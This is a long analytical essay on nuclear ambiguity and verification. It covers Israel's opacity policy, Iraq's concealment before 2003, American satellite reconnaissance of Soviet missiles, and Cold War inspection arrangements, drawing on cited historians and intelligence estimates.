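Khrushchev boasted of missiles he did not have, whereas Israel's governments have refused for more than half a century to say whether they own nuclear weapons, although most other governments believe they do. Scholars call this policy opacity. Its defenders claim that it spared Israel's neighbours the pressure to match a declared bomb. If they are right, a state can sometimes slow an arms race by keeping quiet about what it has.

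Iraq's experience suggests that ambiguity can be dangerous. Saddam Hussein had got rid of almost all his chemical and biological weapons by the end of 1991, but he could not convince the United States that he had, and it invaded in 2003.

Less evidence is available on Israel than on Iraq, whose archives the invading forces captured. Avner Cohen, a leading historian of Israel's nuclear programme, warns that the core facts in his account are "tentative and partial" because the public information is sketchy and unconfirmed.

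### Dimona and the American visits

In 1957 France agreed to help Israel build a nuclear reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert. French engineers also helped with an underground plant that could separate plutonium for bombs from the reactor's used fuel. When American diplomats asked about the site in 1960, an Israeli official told them it was a textile factory. That December, after the story reached the press, Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told parliament that Israel was building a research reactor for peaceful purposes.

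President Kennedy wanted American scientists to inspect Israel's reactor at Dimona, and in 1963 he warned that American support for Israel could weaken if they could not. Scientists visited eight times between 1961 and 1969. Israeli officials controlled the route and the timing, and the visits rarely lasted more than a day. The scientists never found the plutonium plant and reported no evidence of weapons work. Some American officials doubted the findings, but the visits helped both governments avoid a confrontation because each could point to them as proof that the reactor had been inspected.

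In April 1963 Shimon Peres, Israel's deputy defence minister, promised Kennedy that Israel would not introduce nuclear weapons to the region, and certainly would not be the first to do so. Two years later the Israeli government put a version of this promise in a written understanding with Washington, and later governments have repeated it ever since.

The two governments disagreed about what counted as introducing a weapon. In November 1968, during talks about selling Israel Phantom fighter jets, the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, argued that a state had not introduced a weapon that it had neither tested nor announced. The American negotiators thought that possessing one was enough. By Rabin's definition, Israel could keep finished bombs in storage and still truthfully say that it had not introduced nuclear weapons. It may already have been doing so, since Cohen's 1998 history *Israel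 and the Bomb* concludes that Israeli engineers improvised their first devices just before the war of June 1967.

President Nixon settled the matter when he met Prime Minister Golda Meir alone at the White House on 26 September 1969. Neither government has published a record of what they said, but historians have pieced together the outcome from later documents. Israel would not test or announce a weapon, and the United States would stop pushing it to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement in which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The visits to Dimona ended. Two months before the meeting, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had written that the minimum American aim might be to stop Israeli possession from becoming "an established international fact".

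From then on Israel no longer needed to deceive the United States, its main ally, which also wanted the bomb kept quiet. An Israeli announcement would have embarrassed the United States while it was asking other countries to sign the treaty, and might have pushed the Soviet Union to offer Arab states nuclear protection.

### Why the policy survived Vanunu

Israel's military censor can stop newspapers and broadcasters from stating as fact that the country has nuclear weapons. Journalists get round this by attributing the claim to "foreign reports", so Israelis can regularly read about the arsenal without their government having said anything about it.

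In October 1986 the Sunday Times published the most damaging of these foreign reports. Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, had given the paper photographs and a description of the underground plant. Experts who studied his material estimated that Israel could have made 100 to 200 weapons. By the time the story appeared, Israeli agents had lured Vanunu from London to Rome and kidnapped him. A court tried him behind closed doors, and he spent 18 years in prison.

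Israel's policy of opacity survived Vanunu's disclosures because it depended on official silence rather than foreign ignorance. Arab governments had suspected for years that Israel had a bomb, and they could treat his account as another unconfirmed report. They could not have treated a speech by an Israeli prime minister that way. The United States did not want to reopen the bargain of 1969. Israel more or less admitted that Vanunu's story was true by prosecuting him, but this told foreign governments little they did not already believe.

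Later slips did no more harm. In a 2006 television interview, Prime Minister Ehud Olmert seemed to list Israel among the nuclear powers, and his office then insisted he had not meant it.

Israel's policy of nuclear ambiguity was still in place in 2026. Israel remains outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and independent estimates commonly put its arsenal at about 90 warheads. Israeli strategists have long disagreed about whether to declare the arsenal, accept treaties that limit it, or keep the ambiguity under American protection. Iran's nuclear progress gave those who favor declaring it a new argument. But Israel still did not acknowledge having nuclear weapons when it bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

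### The argument that silence calmed the region

Cohen and others argue that Arab leaders could tolerate an Israeli bomb more easily if they didn't have to discuss it publicly. A president who privately believes that Israel has the bomb can talk it over with his generals and do very little. If Israel announces the bomb, his officers, his newspapers and competing Arab leaders will all ask how he means to respond. He then has to start an expensive programme, ask Moscow for protection or admit that he is weaker. As long as Israel stays silent, he can say that the reports are unproven. The argument holds even if nobody is fooled, provided the president would prefer not to build a bomb.

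Egypt is the best example. Within days of the news about Dimona in December 1960, President Gamal Abdel Nasser said that Egypt would obtain nuclear weapons if Israel did. But he never funded a serious bomb programme. Egypt had one small Soviet research reactor and tried and failed to buy a larger one. It signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and ratified it in 1981, by which time its leaders must have had little doubt that Israel had nuclear weapons.

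Other explanations fit Egypt's restraint just as well. Defeat in 1967 left Egypt short of money, and the Soviet Union reportedly refused to supply a bomb. Anwar Sadat, Nasser's successor, wanted American aid and made peace with Israel in 1979. A declared Israeli bomb would not have removed any of these reasons.

India and Pakistan offer a cleaner comparison. By the late 1980s, specialists generally believed that both countries could assemble nuclear weapons, though neither had declared an arsenal. India carried out tests on 11 and 13 May 1998 and announced that it was a nuclear power. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, came under intense domestic pressure to respond, and he ordered tests before the end of the month despite American offers of aid if he held back. India's nuclear strength had hardly changed in those two weeks, so its announcement seems to have prompted Pakistan's tests,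 much as Cohen's argument would predict.

Pakistan built its bomb while India's was still unannounced. Silence on both sides delayed open competition but did not stop either country from preparing for it.

Some Israelis doubted that silence was safer even for Israel. Shai Feldman, an Israeli strategist, argued in 1982 for an openly declared deterrent. He thought that Arab governments would find it clearer and more convincing than silence, and that Israel could then safely withdraw from occupied territory.

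### Maoz and the regional record

Maoz (2003), in *The Mixed Blessing of Israel's Nuclear Policy*, rejects most of the case for opacity. He credits Israel's conventional forces and its leaders' growing willingness to negotiate after the 1973 war, rather than the nuclear policy, for the absence of an all-out Arab attack. He also blames the policy for speeding up the conventional arms race in the Middle East and starting another in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He adds that the secrecy prevented Israelis from debating whether the policy worked. He wants Israel to give up its weapons as part of a regional zone free of them.

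Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, when they had good reason to think it had nuclear weapons. Defenders of the deterrent usually reply that the two countries wanted to recover land they had lost in 1967, not to destroy Israel. That may be true, but their armies were also too weak to destroy it, so the war cannot show whether nuclear or conventional deterrence mattered.

The political scientist Louis René Beres debated the proposed zone with Maoz in an exchange of letters in *Correspondence* (Beres and Maoz, 2004). A hostile article in The Jewish Press (2004) said that Maoz had ignored Arab calls for Israel's annihilation and Iran's pursuit of nuclear weapons while Iran belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. These points are good reasons for Israel to be wary of disarming. They do not show that opacity failed to encourage an arms race, and Iran's programme could even be evidence that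 opacity did encourage one.

The years before 1967 weaken the case for opacity. In his December 1960 speech, Nasser also threatened to attack Israel if it was making a bomb, and in 1966 he spoke again of a preventive war, meaning a war to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Egyptian aircraft flew over Dimona in May 1967. Most historians do not regard the reactor as a main cause of the war that followed, but it worried both sides, and Israeli commanders feared an air raid on it. At that stage, ambiguity gave Egypt a reason to attack before Israel finished a weapon. It became safer once Israel probably had one, because an attacker then had to consider nuclear retaliation.

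Some of Maoz's best evidence comes from Iraq. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter of Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025), reports that Saddam complained in 1978 that Israel's nuclear monopoly let it draw "red lines" for the Arabs, so he felt the pressure without an Israeli declaration. After he became president in 1979, he ordered his scientists to explore a weapon.

In June 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which was under international safeguards. Saddam responded by giving the nuclear programme more resources and hiding it better. His scientists avoided foreign help that might alert intelligence agencies. Doing without that help ruled out a plutonium bomb, so they turned to several methods of enriching uranium, and in 1986 they succeeded in separating uranium isotopes. Pauly reports that Israeli intelligence began to hear of the enrichment work only in 1989, and that the extent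 of the work surprised the United States after the 1991 Gulf War.

Iran also gave Saddam a reason to want such weapons, and later it was the main one. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, published its findings in 2004 in the Duelfer report, named after the group's head, Charles Duelfer. The report's key findings, in *Regime Strategic Intent*, describe Iran as Saddam's pre-eminent motive for wanting to rebuild his arsenal after 1991, and the balance with Israel as secondary.

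The other regional programmes also had mixed motives. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya reportedly tried to buy a bomb from China around 1970. He later bought enrichment equipment from Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, and gave up the equipment in 2003. He often mentioned Israel, but he also wanted standing among Arab leaders. Iran revived its nuclear work in the 1980s, during a war in which Iraq was attacking its soldiers with chemical weapons, and later worried about American forces in the Gulf. Syria's programme is easier to connect with Israel, which in 2007 bombed a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help.

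Syria had also built up chemical weapons, which many analysts regard as its answer to Israel's nuclear arsenal. Egypt still refuses to join the treaty banning chemical weapons as long as Israel stays outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In these two cases, Maoz's claim about a wider unconventional arms race looks stronger than his claim about nuclear programmes.

### Opacity compared with what?

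Cohen and Maoz disagree less than they seem to, because they compare opacity with different alternatives. Cohen asks whether an undeclared bomb caused less trouble than a declared one would have, while Maoz compares it with having no bomb, which he would prefer. If Saddam wanted a weapon because Israel had one, that is a reason for Israel not to have built the bomb, but it is a reason to have declared it only if an announcement would have made him less interested, which is hard to believe.

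Israel's nuclear ambiguity could have slowed an arms race only if three conditions held. First, at least some neighbouring leaders had to want an excuse for restraint, which fits Egypt after 1967 but not Saddam's Iraq. Second, an Israeli declaration had to be likely to put those leaders under pressure they could not resist, as India's did in Pakistan. Third, the uncertainty had to not frighten them into preparing for a much larger arsenal than Israel had. There is little good evidence on the third condition because Arab archives are mostly closed.

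Israel's silence probably made it easier for Egypt to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and for the United States to keep supporting Israel. But it seems to have done little to restrain leaders who already wanted a bomb, because they acted on what they believed without waiting for an announcement.

### What Iraq hid after 1991

The ceasefire after the Gulf War required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons under United Nations inspection. Economic sanctions would stay until the Security Council was satisfied. According to a lecture by Braut-Hegghammer (2023), Iraq's scientists advised a full confession because they doubted that such large programmes could stay hidden. But Hussein Kamel, Saddam's powerful son-in-law, chose to declare only what foreigners already knew.

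Inspectors soon caught Iraq hiding equipment for its nuclear programme, photographing a convoy of trucks carrying it away in the summer of 1991. The government still had thousands of undeclared chemical weapons and some biological ones. It now feared what would happen if it admitted to them, so it destroyed them in secret. This also destroyed the best proof that the weapons were gone, because the inspectors were trying to account for every warhead and could not count what the Iraqis had burned, blown up or buried.

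The popular explanation after the invasion was that Saddam had been bluffing. The Acronym Institute quotes Duelfer as saying that Saddam "purposely gave an ambiguous impression about possession as a deterrent to Iran". On this account, he needed Washington to believe the weapons were gone, because sanctions would otherwise continue, but he also needed Tehran to suspect that some remained.

RFE/RL reported that many of Saddam Hussein's own senior officers did not know until late 2002 whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In a recorded meeting in 1998, Saddam assured his colleagues that there was nothing left, "not even one screw", and said he was afraid they might think otherwise. Braut-Hegghammer says senior officials did not believe him.

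Historians who have since studied the captured records give less weight to the bluff. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) argues that Iraq's leaders were trapped by their first lies, because each new admission made foreign governments more suspicious and an end to sanctions less likely, while continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. The leaders also struggled to make their own staff obey. When they finally ordered full cooperation, some officials ignored the order, and some hid documents in their gardens.

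Pauly finds no new evidence that Saddam was trying to frighten Iran or domestic enemies. In his reading, the Iraqis feared punishment for whatever they revealed, so they admitted what they thought the other side already knew. He thinks Braut-Hegghammer blames Iraqi mismanagement too much, because the United States never made a believable promise that honesty would end the sanctions.

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that Iraq also resisted inspectors because anyone who learned enough to clear it of hiding weapons might also learn how to kill Saddam. The agency that concealed the weapons programmes also guarded him, and the CIA, which was supporting attempts to overthrow him, had penetrated the inspection teams.

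The private recordings are probably better evidence of Saddam's motives than what he and his ministers said as prisoners. The Duelfer report warns that detainees feared prosecution and shaped their answers accordingly. Its finding about Iran may still be partly right, because UN inspectors had suggested in 1992, before any interrogation, that Iraq was afraid of looking weak to its neighbours. But most of Iraq's ambiguity seems to have come from fear and earlier lies rather than a plan to deter anyone.

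### Why finding nothing did not reassure

By October 1991 the CIA had concluded that Iraq was hiding things more to keep its options open than to conceal past offences. Braut-Hegghammer calls this a sensible judgement at the time, but says nobody seriously revisited it as Iraq's behaviour changed. In 1992 UN inspectors privately told Washington and London that Iraq's weapons no longer threatened the region and that the remaining work was essentially accounting.

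When Hussein Kamel defected to Jordan in August 1995, Saddam's officials did not know how much he would reveal, so they moved boxes of hidden documents to a chicken farm he owned and hinted to inspectors that they should look there. According to a CIA review in 2004, this was a genuine attempt by Iraq to admit what it had hidden while saving face, and major concealment ended in 1995. At the time, Western analysts took the documents as proof that Iraq confessed only when caught. Iraq's greater openness made it look more dangerous because the new evidence showed how well it had lied before.

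Sanctions also stopped giving Iraq a reason to cooperate. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with or without inspectors. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes.

When inspectors returned in November 2002, they found no stockpiles. How much this should have changed American minds depends on how likely the inspectors were to find weapons if they existed. For example, a hypothetical analyst thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Iraq has hidden weapons. If she expects inspectors to find such weapons nine times out of ten, a fruitless search should lower her estimate to about 29 per cent. If she thinks Iraq hides weapons so well that inspectors would find them only one time in ten, her estimate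 should fall to about 78 per cent.

American analysts reasoned more like the second case. Coe and Vaynman say that the intelligence agencies' belief in continuing programmes rested almost entirely on presumption, and that the agencies were not surprised by the lack of direct evidence because they knew Iraq was skilled at concealment. Iraq had lied so often that the suspicion was reasonable. But inspections are nearly worthless to an analyst who assumes that the other side can hide anything, and this assumption comes close to worst-case inference.

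Iraqi officials made matters worse by telling their staff never to mention nerve gas. They feared that someone would take the words as a sign of a violation, but the inspectors suspected them of cleaning up the evidence. Duelfer later said the inspectors' return had been a "key indicator" that Iraq had no large stockpiles (PBS, 2004). President Bush wondered afterwards why Saddam Hussein, if he had no such weapons, would bring on a war he was almost certain to lose. But Iraqi officials had told the chief inspectors in February 2003 that war was coming whatever Iraq did.

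### Doubt that deters and doubt that provokes

In their 2008 paper *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström explain how a small power might protect itself from a big one simply by refusing inspections, so that the big power never learns whether the small power has dangerous weapons.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, the big power gains 1 if it attacks an unarmed state and loses 3 if it attacks an armed one. If the state is armed with probability p, the expected value of an attack is (1 − p) − 3p, which is negative when p is above one in four. An unarmed state that lets inspectors in reveals its weakness and can expect an attack. If it refuses, the big power stays away as long as it believes p is above one in four.

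Ambiguity can replace real weapons, so fewer states need to build them. It cannot replace them completely, because if no state ever armed, nobody would have reason to fear one that refused inspections. The big power may benefit when fewer states arm, but it also makes damaging mistakes about which ones have weapons, so Baliga and Sjöström do not treat ambiguity as good for everyone.

This logic fails when the suspected weapons are themselves the reason to attack. Suppose the big power fears a programme that has not yet produced a usable bomb. It gains 4 if it invades and destroys one, and loses 1 if it invades and finds none. If the chance of a programme is q, an attack is worth 4q − (1 − q), which is positive when q is above one in five. More doubt makes war more likely here. Saddam may have hoped that doubt about his weapons would deter Tehran, but it also encouraged Washington to weigh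 an attack in this way.

This does not prove that uncertainty caused the invasion. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva argues that the main American motive was to prevent suspected Iraqi nuclear armament. Scholars disagree about the motive, and *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) sorts them into two camps. The security school emphasizes weapons and terrorism, while the hegemony school thinks the war was meant to preserve and extend American dominance. If the hegemony school is right, perfect information about Iraq's weapons might have removed the public case for war but not the motive. Pauly thinks that by 2003 Saddam could have done nothing to avoid the invasion, and notes that Bush told an interviewer in April 2002 he had made up his mind that Saddam must go.

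Israel's neighbours and Iraq's enemies also held different beliefs about what weapons each country might be hiding. Arab governments thought Israel had a usable bomb, and apparently they were right, so an announcement would have told them little and an attack would have risked retaliation. The United States wrongly thought Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and invaded even though it expected its troops to face chemical attack.

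Ambiguity depended on protection as much as on what rivals believed. After 1969 Israel had the support of the United States, which stopped asking about its weapons and helped to keep others from pressing the issue. Iraq had the support of France, Russia and China, which argued for easing sanctions but would not fight on its behalf. After 1967, Israel's neighbours could not easily destroy its arsenal, whereas the United States could invade Iraq, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, denying both countries the ambiguity from which it benefited.

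## What satellite reconnaissance corrected and what it missed

In Israel and Iraq, foreign governments relied heavily on visits that the host could restrict or obstruct. The Soviet Union allowed no such visits, so the United States photographed it from aircraft and, from August 1960, from satellites. Within about thirteen months of the first satellite photographs, American intelligence agencies had dropped most of the missile gap from their estimates. They could count existing Soviet missiles well, but their later forecasts of missile numbers were mostly too low.

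### What the U-2 could settle

The U-2 was a spy plane that flew at about 70,000 feet, out of reach of Soviet fighters. U-2s first crossed the Soviet Union in July 1956 and made about two dozen flights over it before a Soviet missile shot one down on 1 May 1960.

U-2 photographs were good evidence against the supposed bomber gap. Heavy bombers need long runways, and analysts knew where most of the suitable airfields were. Once photographs showed few bombers at the main bases, there were not many places left where hundreds more could be. Missiles were harder to rule out because a launch site could be almost anywhere near a railway.

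The columnist Joseph Alsop, who said he had invented the phrase "missile gap", compared judging the Soviet missile force from U-2 photographs to working out the geography of Connecticut from photographs of Greenwich. In a comment published with *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)*, a 1974 article by Albert Wohlstetter, he recalled that about 30 per cent of intelligence officials still feared a gap in October 1960. He claimed that doing nothing had therefore meant a 30 per cent chance of national destruction. He confused the share of officials who were worried with the probability that they were right, and he treated a Soviet lead as if it meant a Soviet attack. But he was right that the photographs did not rule out a large hidden force.

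The chance of missing every missile site depends heavily on how much of the possible area the cameras covered. Suppose the Soviet Union had ten missile complexes, scattered at random over the areas that could hold them. If cameras had covered a tenth of those areas, there would be a 35 per cent chance of seeing none of the ten (0.9¹⁰). If they had covered half, the chance would be about one in a thousand (0.5¹⁰). Both chances are higher if the builders can predict where the cameras will go, and Soviet radar did track the U-2.

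### How Corona worked

Corona was a satellite programme run by the CIA and the Air Force, which told the public that the launches were for research. A camera in orbit exposed a roll of film, which the satellite dropped in a capsule. The capsule parachuted down over the Pacific, where an aircraft tried to hook it in mid-air.

The first 12 attempts to reach orbit or return film failed, according to the encyclopedia article *Satellites, Spy*. In August 1960 the thirteenth flight returned a capsule, and the fourteenth returned photographs. These covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined but were much less detailed, and objects smaller than about 35 feet across did not show up clearly. Analysts could still recognise a launch complex by its layout of roads, fences and pads, but could not examine the missile itself.

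Analysts already had a list of suspected areas, and satellite pictures let them check each one. They also knew what to look for, because deployed launch sites closely resembled the installations at the Soviet test ranges. Cloud spoiled many pictures, so an area sometimes stayed on the list until a later satellite passed over it on a clear day.

### The estimate of September 1961

*Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), written for a CIA official that May, lists how many Soviet ICBMs the agencies had predicted a year earlier would be on launchers by mid-1961: 150 according to the CIA, 50 according to the Army and Navy, and 200 according to the Air Force. In June the agencies' joint estimate was 50 to 100. A memorandum written soon afterwards, and published by the Office of the Historian, described this estimate as "probably too high" and reported opinions ranging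 from "a few" to 125.

In September the agencies lowered their joint estimate to between 10 and 25. Even the low end was more than twice the later count of four, but the agencies had removed most of the error in three months.

The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the published text of the September estimate, explains the range of 10 to 25. The agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half of the territory where ICBM deployment was most likely. They had identified five confirmed or possible complexes, two of them in places they had not previously suspected. Many other suspected areas had turned out to have none, and four were still under consideration. The agencies arrived at 10 by assuming that the Soviet Union could fire only a token salvo, from the test range and perhaps one finished complex, and at 25 by allowing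 for a few more complexes that they had not found.

The agencies also forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the later count was 91. The Air Force dissented again, estimating about 50 launchers for mid-1961 and about 250 for mid-1963, but the new evidence had led even it to cut its June figure for mid-1961 by more than half.

The same search confirmed a much larger Soviet force aimed at Europe. Analysts firmly identified about 50 sites in the western Soviet Union, with some 200 pads for medium-range missiles. They had estimated the size of this force about right, but had believed the missiles were in mobile units. They now found that most or all used fixed sites.

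The estimate drew on activity at the test range as well as satellite photographs, though censors have removed most references to sources from the published version. The military writer John D. Gresham says it also used some of the material from Oleg Penkovsky, the Soviet colonel who had called the gap a hoax. Photographs could confirm a spy's report that analysts would otherwise have had to take on trust.

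In March 1967 President Lyndon Johnson told an audience in Nashville that space photography alone had been worth ten times the cost of the whole space programme. Before the photography, he said, "We were harboring fears we didn't need to harbor." He also said the country had built things it did not need. However, the American missile build-up continued long after September 1961.

### Satellites and surprise attack

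Better information may make war less likely even when it does not reduce spending on weapons. The political scientists Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke tested this by comparing states' ownership of reconnaissance satellites with records of militarised disputes between states from 1950 to 2010. They report in an article for the Lowy Institute that states with their own satellites were significantly less likely to suffer a large-scale attack, even after accounting for power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

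Their explanation is that a large attack works best as a surprise, and satellites make surprise difficult. Governments can also admit to owning them. A country that discovers a human spy can cut off his access, but it cannot easily stop a satellite from passing overhead. A potential attacker therefore knows the other side is watching, and the other side has less reason to strike first out of fear.

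The two researchers' summaries give the direction of this effect but not its size, so it is hard to say how many attacks satellites may have prevented. Nuclear weapons could also explain the effect, since the United States, the Soviet Union and China all had them before they had spy satellites. The data include only about a decade in which good commercial images were available, although a limited test suggested that those images helped too. The study is about attacks, so it cannot show whether satellite owners bought fewer weapons.

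In early 2022, as Russian troops gathered near Ukraine, Early and Gartzke wrote in Good Authority that satellites could show what was happening but not why. They thought exposure might make Vladimir Putin hesitate, but he invaded. In a later article for 360info, they wrote that even a generally effective deterrent sometimes fails. The satellites had shown the troops accurately, but, as the article noted, many observers took the build-up for a bluff.

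### Good counts, low forecasts

Johnson spoke in Nashville while the Soviet missile force was growing fast. *Is There A Strategic Arms Race?* (Wohlstetter, 1974) reports that the number of operational Soviet ICBM launchers rose from 340 to 720 between October 1966 and October 1967. American officials had not expected this. In 1965 McNamara had seen no indication that the Soviet Union wanted a strategic nuclear force as large as America's.

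Wohlstetter reviewed defence secretaries' annual statements to Congress from 1962 to 1972. He compared every long-range prediction of Soviet missile and bomber numbers that he could check by mid-1972 with later official counts. He left out short-range predictions that mainly concerned launchers already under construction. The secretaries had said the top of their range was above the highest intelligence estimate, so these figures should have been especially prone to exaggeration.

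| Soviet weapon | Predictions | Midpoint too high | Top of range reached the real number | Average midpoint as a share of the real number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 11 | 0 | 2 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 3 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 2 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 2 | 77% |

The errors were larger than the table suggests, because part of each predicted force already existed. When Wohlstetter counted only weapons not yet started, the real increase averaged three times the midpoint of the predictions for ICBMs and about double for submarine-launched missiles.

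Estimates of how many Soviet launchers already under construction would be finished by a given date were off by only 2 or 3 per cent on average. Satellites could find a silo while workers were still digging it, roughly 18 months before it was ready, but they could not detect silos that Soviet leaders had not yet ordered.

Wohlstetter thought the low forecasts were partly a reaction to the embarrassment of the missile gap. They also reflected mirror-imaging, since many American strategists believed that about 200 missiles were enough to deter an attack and assumed that Soviet leaders agreed. When construction paused, perhaps because of winter weather or a change to a new model, some officials and outside advisers concluded that the programme was levelling off. The CIA's later review, *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, also finds that estimates in the 1960s tended to be too low and that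 the agencies failed to recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or pass the United States.

Most of Wohlstetter's 51 predictions, however, concern the same build-up, and officials who misjudged it one year were likely to repeat the mistake the next, so the predictions are not 51 separate tests. They show that American forecasts could stay too low for years, but not that forecasts are usually too low.

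### What the count left out

Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone replied that few analysts had claimed that the United States *invariably* overestimated Soviet forces. They described a more mixed pattern, in which Americans were slow to believe that the Soviet Union could invent something, then too quick to assume that the Soviets could mass-produce it, and finally surprised when production went on for so long.

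Wohlstetter's critics also accused him of counting the wrong things. The danger from a missile depends on its accuracy and on how many warheads it carries, and American officials had expected the Soviet Union to improve both sooner than it did. In 1970 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird said that the Soviet Union might have MIRVs, several warheads on one missile that can each hit a different target, as early as mid-1971. It first deployed them in 1974. McNamara used forecasts of Chinese ICBMs to justify an American missile defence, but those missiles repeatedly failed to appear as forecast.

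Paul Nitze, a former Pentagon official who largely agreed with Wohlstetter, recalled an overestimate from the early 1960s. The forecast was that the Soviet Union would deploy 2,000 long-range anti-missile interceptors and another 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By 1974 it had fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones. The United States had put MIRVs on its missiles partly to get past the expected defences. Nitze thought the forecast had been reasonable, since Soviet engineers had tested such a system, and that the Soviet Union dropped it partly because of American MIRVs. If he was right, the forecast proved false partly because the United States acted on it.

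These replies show that Americans could underestimate what was easy to count and, in the same decade, overestimate what was hard to count. They do not refute Wohlstetter's figures.

Paul C. Warnke, another former defence official, did not dispute the figures either. *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (Warnke, 2019), by his grandson Paul S. Warnke, recounts his answer that a lead in nuclear weapons had no practical use, and his proposal that the United States suspend many of its new programmes and see whether the Soviet Union did the same. Better photographs could not settle that disagreement, because it was about how much the numbers mattered.

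### Team B

In 1976 critics of the CIA got a chance to test its estimates. The president's board of outside intelligence advisers had asked for a competing analysis, and George H. W. Bush, the agency's director, agreed to let teams of outsiders, later known as Team B, study the same secret material as his analysts. One panel examined Soviet air defences and another the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The best-known panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes and including Nitze, examined Soviet strategic objectives.

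Pipes's panel argued that the CIA relied too much on what satellites and other technical systems could measure, and inferred Soviet motives from American ideas about deterrence. Wohlstetter's forecasts partly supported this complaint. The panel drew instead on Soviet military writings and history, and concluded that Soviet leaders wanted superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war.

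An estimate of Soviet intentions was much harder to test than a count of missiles. A large new missile could mean that Soviet leaders wanted to strike first, or that they feared an American strike and wanted some weapons to survive it. The panel's members had mostly held hawkish views before they saw the files, so the exercise tested the CIA's assumptions better than it tested theirs. After 15 years of satellite photographs, the panel still reasoned from the worst case. It found no sign of a Soviet system that could track submarines without using sound, but suggested that one might exist anyway.

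Some of Team B's claims were specific enough to check. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the real number was less than half that. Its accuracy panel also thought Soviet missiles were more accurate than the CIA believed. According to press reports in 1985, the CIA now judged that the SS-19, one of the most feared Soviet missiles, was about a third less accurate than it had thought.

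Accuracy mattered because many Americans feared a "window of vulnerability", a period in which Soviet ICBMs could destroy most American ones in their silos. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), Pavel Podvig writes that the Soviet Union was adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year in the mid-1970s, and that some American projections reached 14,000 by the mid-1980s. The Soviet Union ended up with fewer than half that many. Satellites had counted the silos correctly throughout, but Podvig concludes that the United States seriously overestimated what the Soviet ICBM force could do and that the window never existed.

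### Which exaggerations observation cures

Observation works best at correcting inflated counts of things that are large, outdoors and slow to build. Coverage must be wide enough for an empty photograph to be evidence of absence, as it was in September 1961 but not a year earlier. Observation also gives warning of new construction. The September estimate judged that the Soviets would need a major site-building programme to add 100 or more launchers a year, and that American intelligence would detect it. A government that expects such warning can wait for evidence before it builds, instead of preparing at once for everything a rival might do.

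That reassurance weakens when a rival can improve a weapon without changing how it looks from above, and satellites cannot show what the rival intends. Even with satellites, officials can emphasise what is possible over what is likely. Greg Thielmann of the Arms Control Association notes that in 1998 a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld warned that several countries could deploy ICBMs within five years. A 1999 intelligence estimate included the most likely outcomes but gave priority to the ICBMs Iran "could" test in the following decade, during which Iran tested none.

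## Data exchanges, inspections and their security cost

A satellite can photograph a missile silo but cannot show how many warheads the missile inside carries. A government needs its rival's help to find that out, and the Soviet Union refused to give it for most of the Cold War. Eventually the two superpowers signed treaties under which they told each other where they kept thousands of nuclear weapons and let the other side's officers check. The last of these treaties expired on 5 February 2026.

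### From Open Skies to declared numbers

American officials saw early on that inspections would help both sides' spies. In a 1951 estimate quoted by Coe and Vaynman, the CIA wrote that the United States wanted to learn as much as possible about Soviet forces while revealing as little as possible about its own, and called these aims "largely contradictory". The agency recommended limiting what inspectors could see, although it thought only unrestricted inspection would fully expose Soviet forces.

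At a summit in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military sites and let each other's aircraft photograph them. Soviet leaders refused the offer, known as Open Skies, saying that the flights would be used for spying. Their concern was reasonable, since the photographs would have helped American officers choose targets. But the refusal did not protect Soviet secrets for long. Within a year American U-2s were crossing the Soviet Union without permission, and Corona satellites followed in 1960.

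A refusal like this is weak evidence that a state has something to hide, partly because the offer may not be serious. Coe and Vaynman report that American officials sometimes proposed inspections they would not have accepted themselves, because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse and look bad.

The superpowers came closer to agreement over nuclear tests. Instruments outside the Soviet Union could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year, and Khrushchev was offering up to three. According to an American government paper from that year, Soviet leaders mainly feared that the visits would help the United States find targets, and they also disliked having any authority on Soviet soil that they did not control. In August the two countries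 and Britain banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground.

In 1972, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced limits on missile launchers without inspections. Each side would check the other with its own "national technical means", chiefly satellites. Each also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them, although the Soviet Union had rejected Open Skies as spying 17 years earlier.

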